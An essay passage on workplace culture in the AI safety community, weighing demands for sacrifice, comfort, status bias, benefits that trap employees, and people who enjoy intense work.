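A comfortable community may attract people who don't care much about AI safety, and those who benefit enough personally will stay. Patheos explains demands for sacrifice as a way to screen out such people. But long hours are a poor test of commitment, because a woman with a sick father may be unable to work them however worried she is about AI, and a man may work them only to prove his worth. An employer would learn more about either of them from a paid trial task.

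Austerity doesn't keep self-interest out either. *Embracing selfishness* argues that status, including belonging and feeling appreciated, can distort people's reasoning even when no money is involved. Better pay would add to this problem. Someone with a good salary, a nice office and most of her friends in AI safety has a strong reason not to notice evidence that the danger is smaller than she thought. The researcher who came to believe that alignment would turn out fine would find it harder to say so.

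Comfort might also dull people's sense of urgency, as the person who replied to Constantin feared. Arnold had a different impression of the same community, writing that over ten years the Mission had acquired serious infrastructure while people had put much less deliberate effort into building a home. Most of these proposals don't try to change people's beliefs about AI, so the objection that strain and effort have a common cause counts less against them than against telling people not to worry. For example, Hanna can have a twelve-month contract and still work late before a release.

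Benefits can also trap people, as they did some members of Leverage Research. Savings, skills and a good reference are safer because Hanna can take them with her if she leaves. Benefits she would lose by leaving, such as a room in her employer's house or a therapist on its staff, make it harder for her to say no to her director.

Finally, some people want an intense community, and they may be right to. Arnold values feeling part of something bigger than himself, with something powerful behind him. Many effective altruists say the movement has been good for their mental health. A person who loves working 60 hours a week among friends is already getting what she wants, and she would lose something if her colleagues all went home at five. Of the Generator residents, who spent the same summer in the same building, one felt less lonely there and another burned out.
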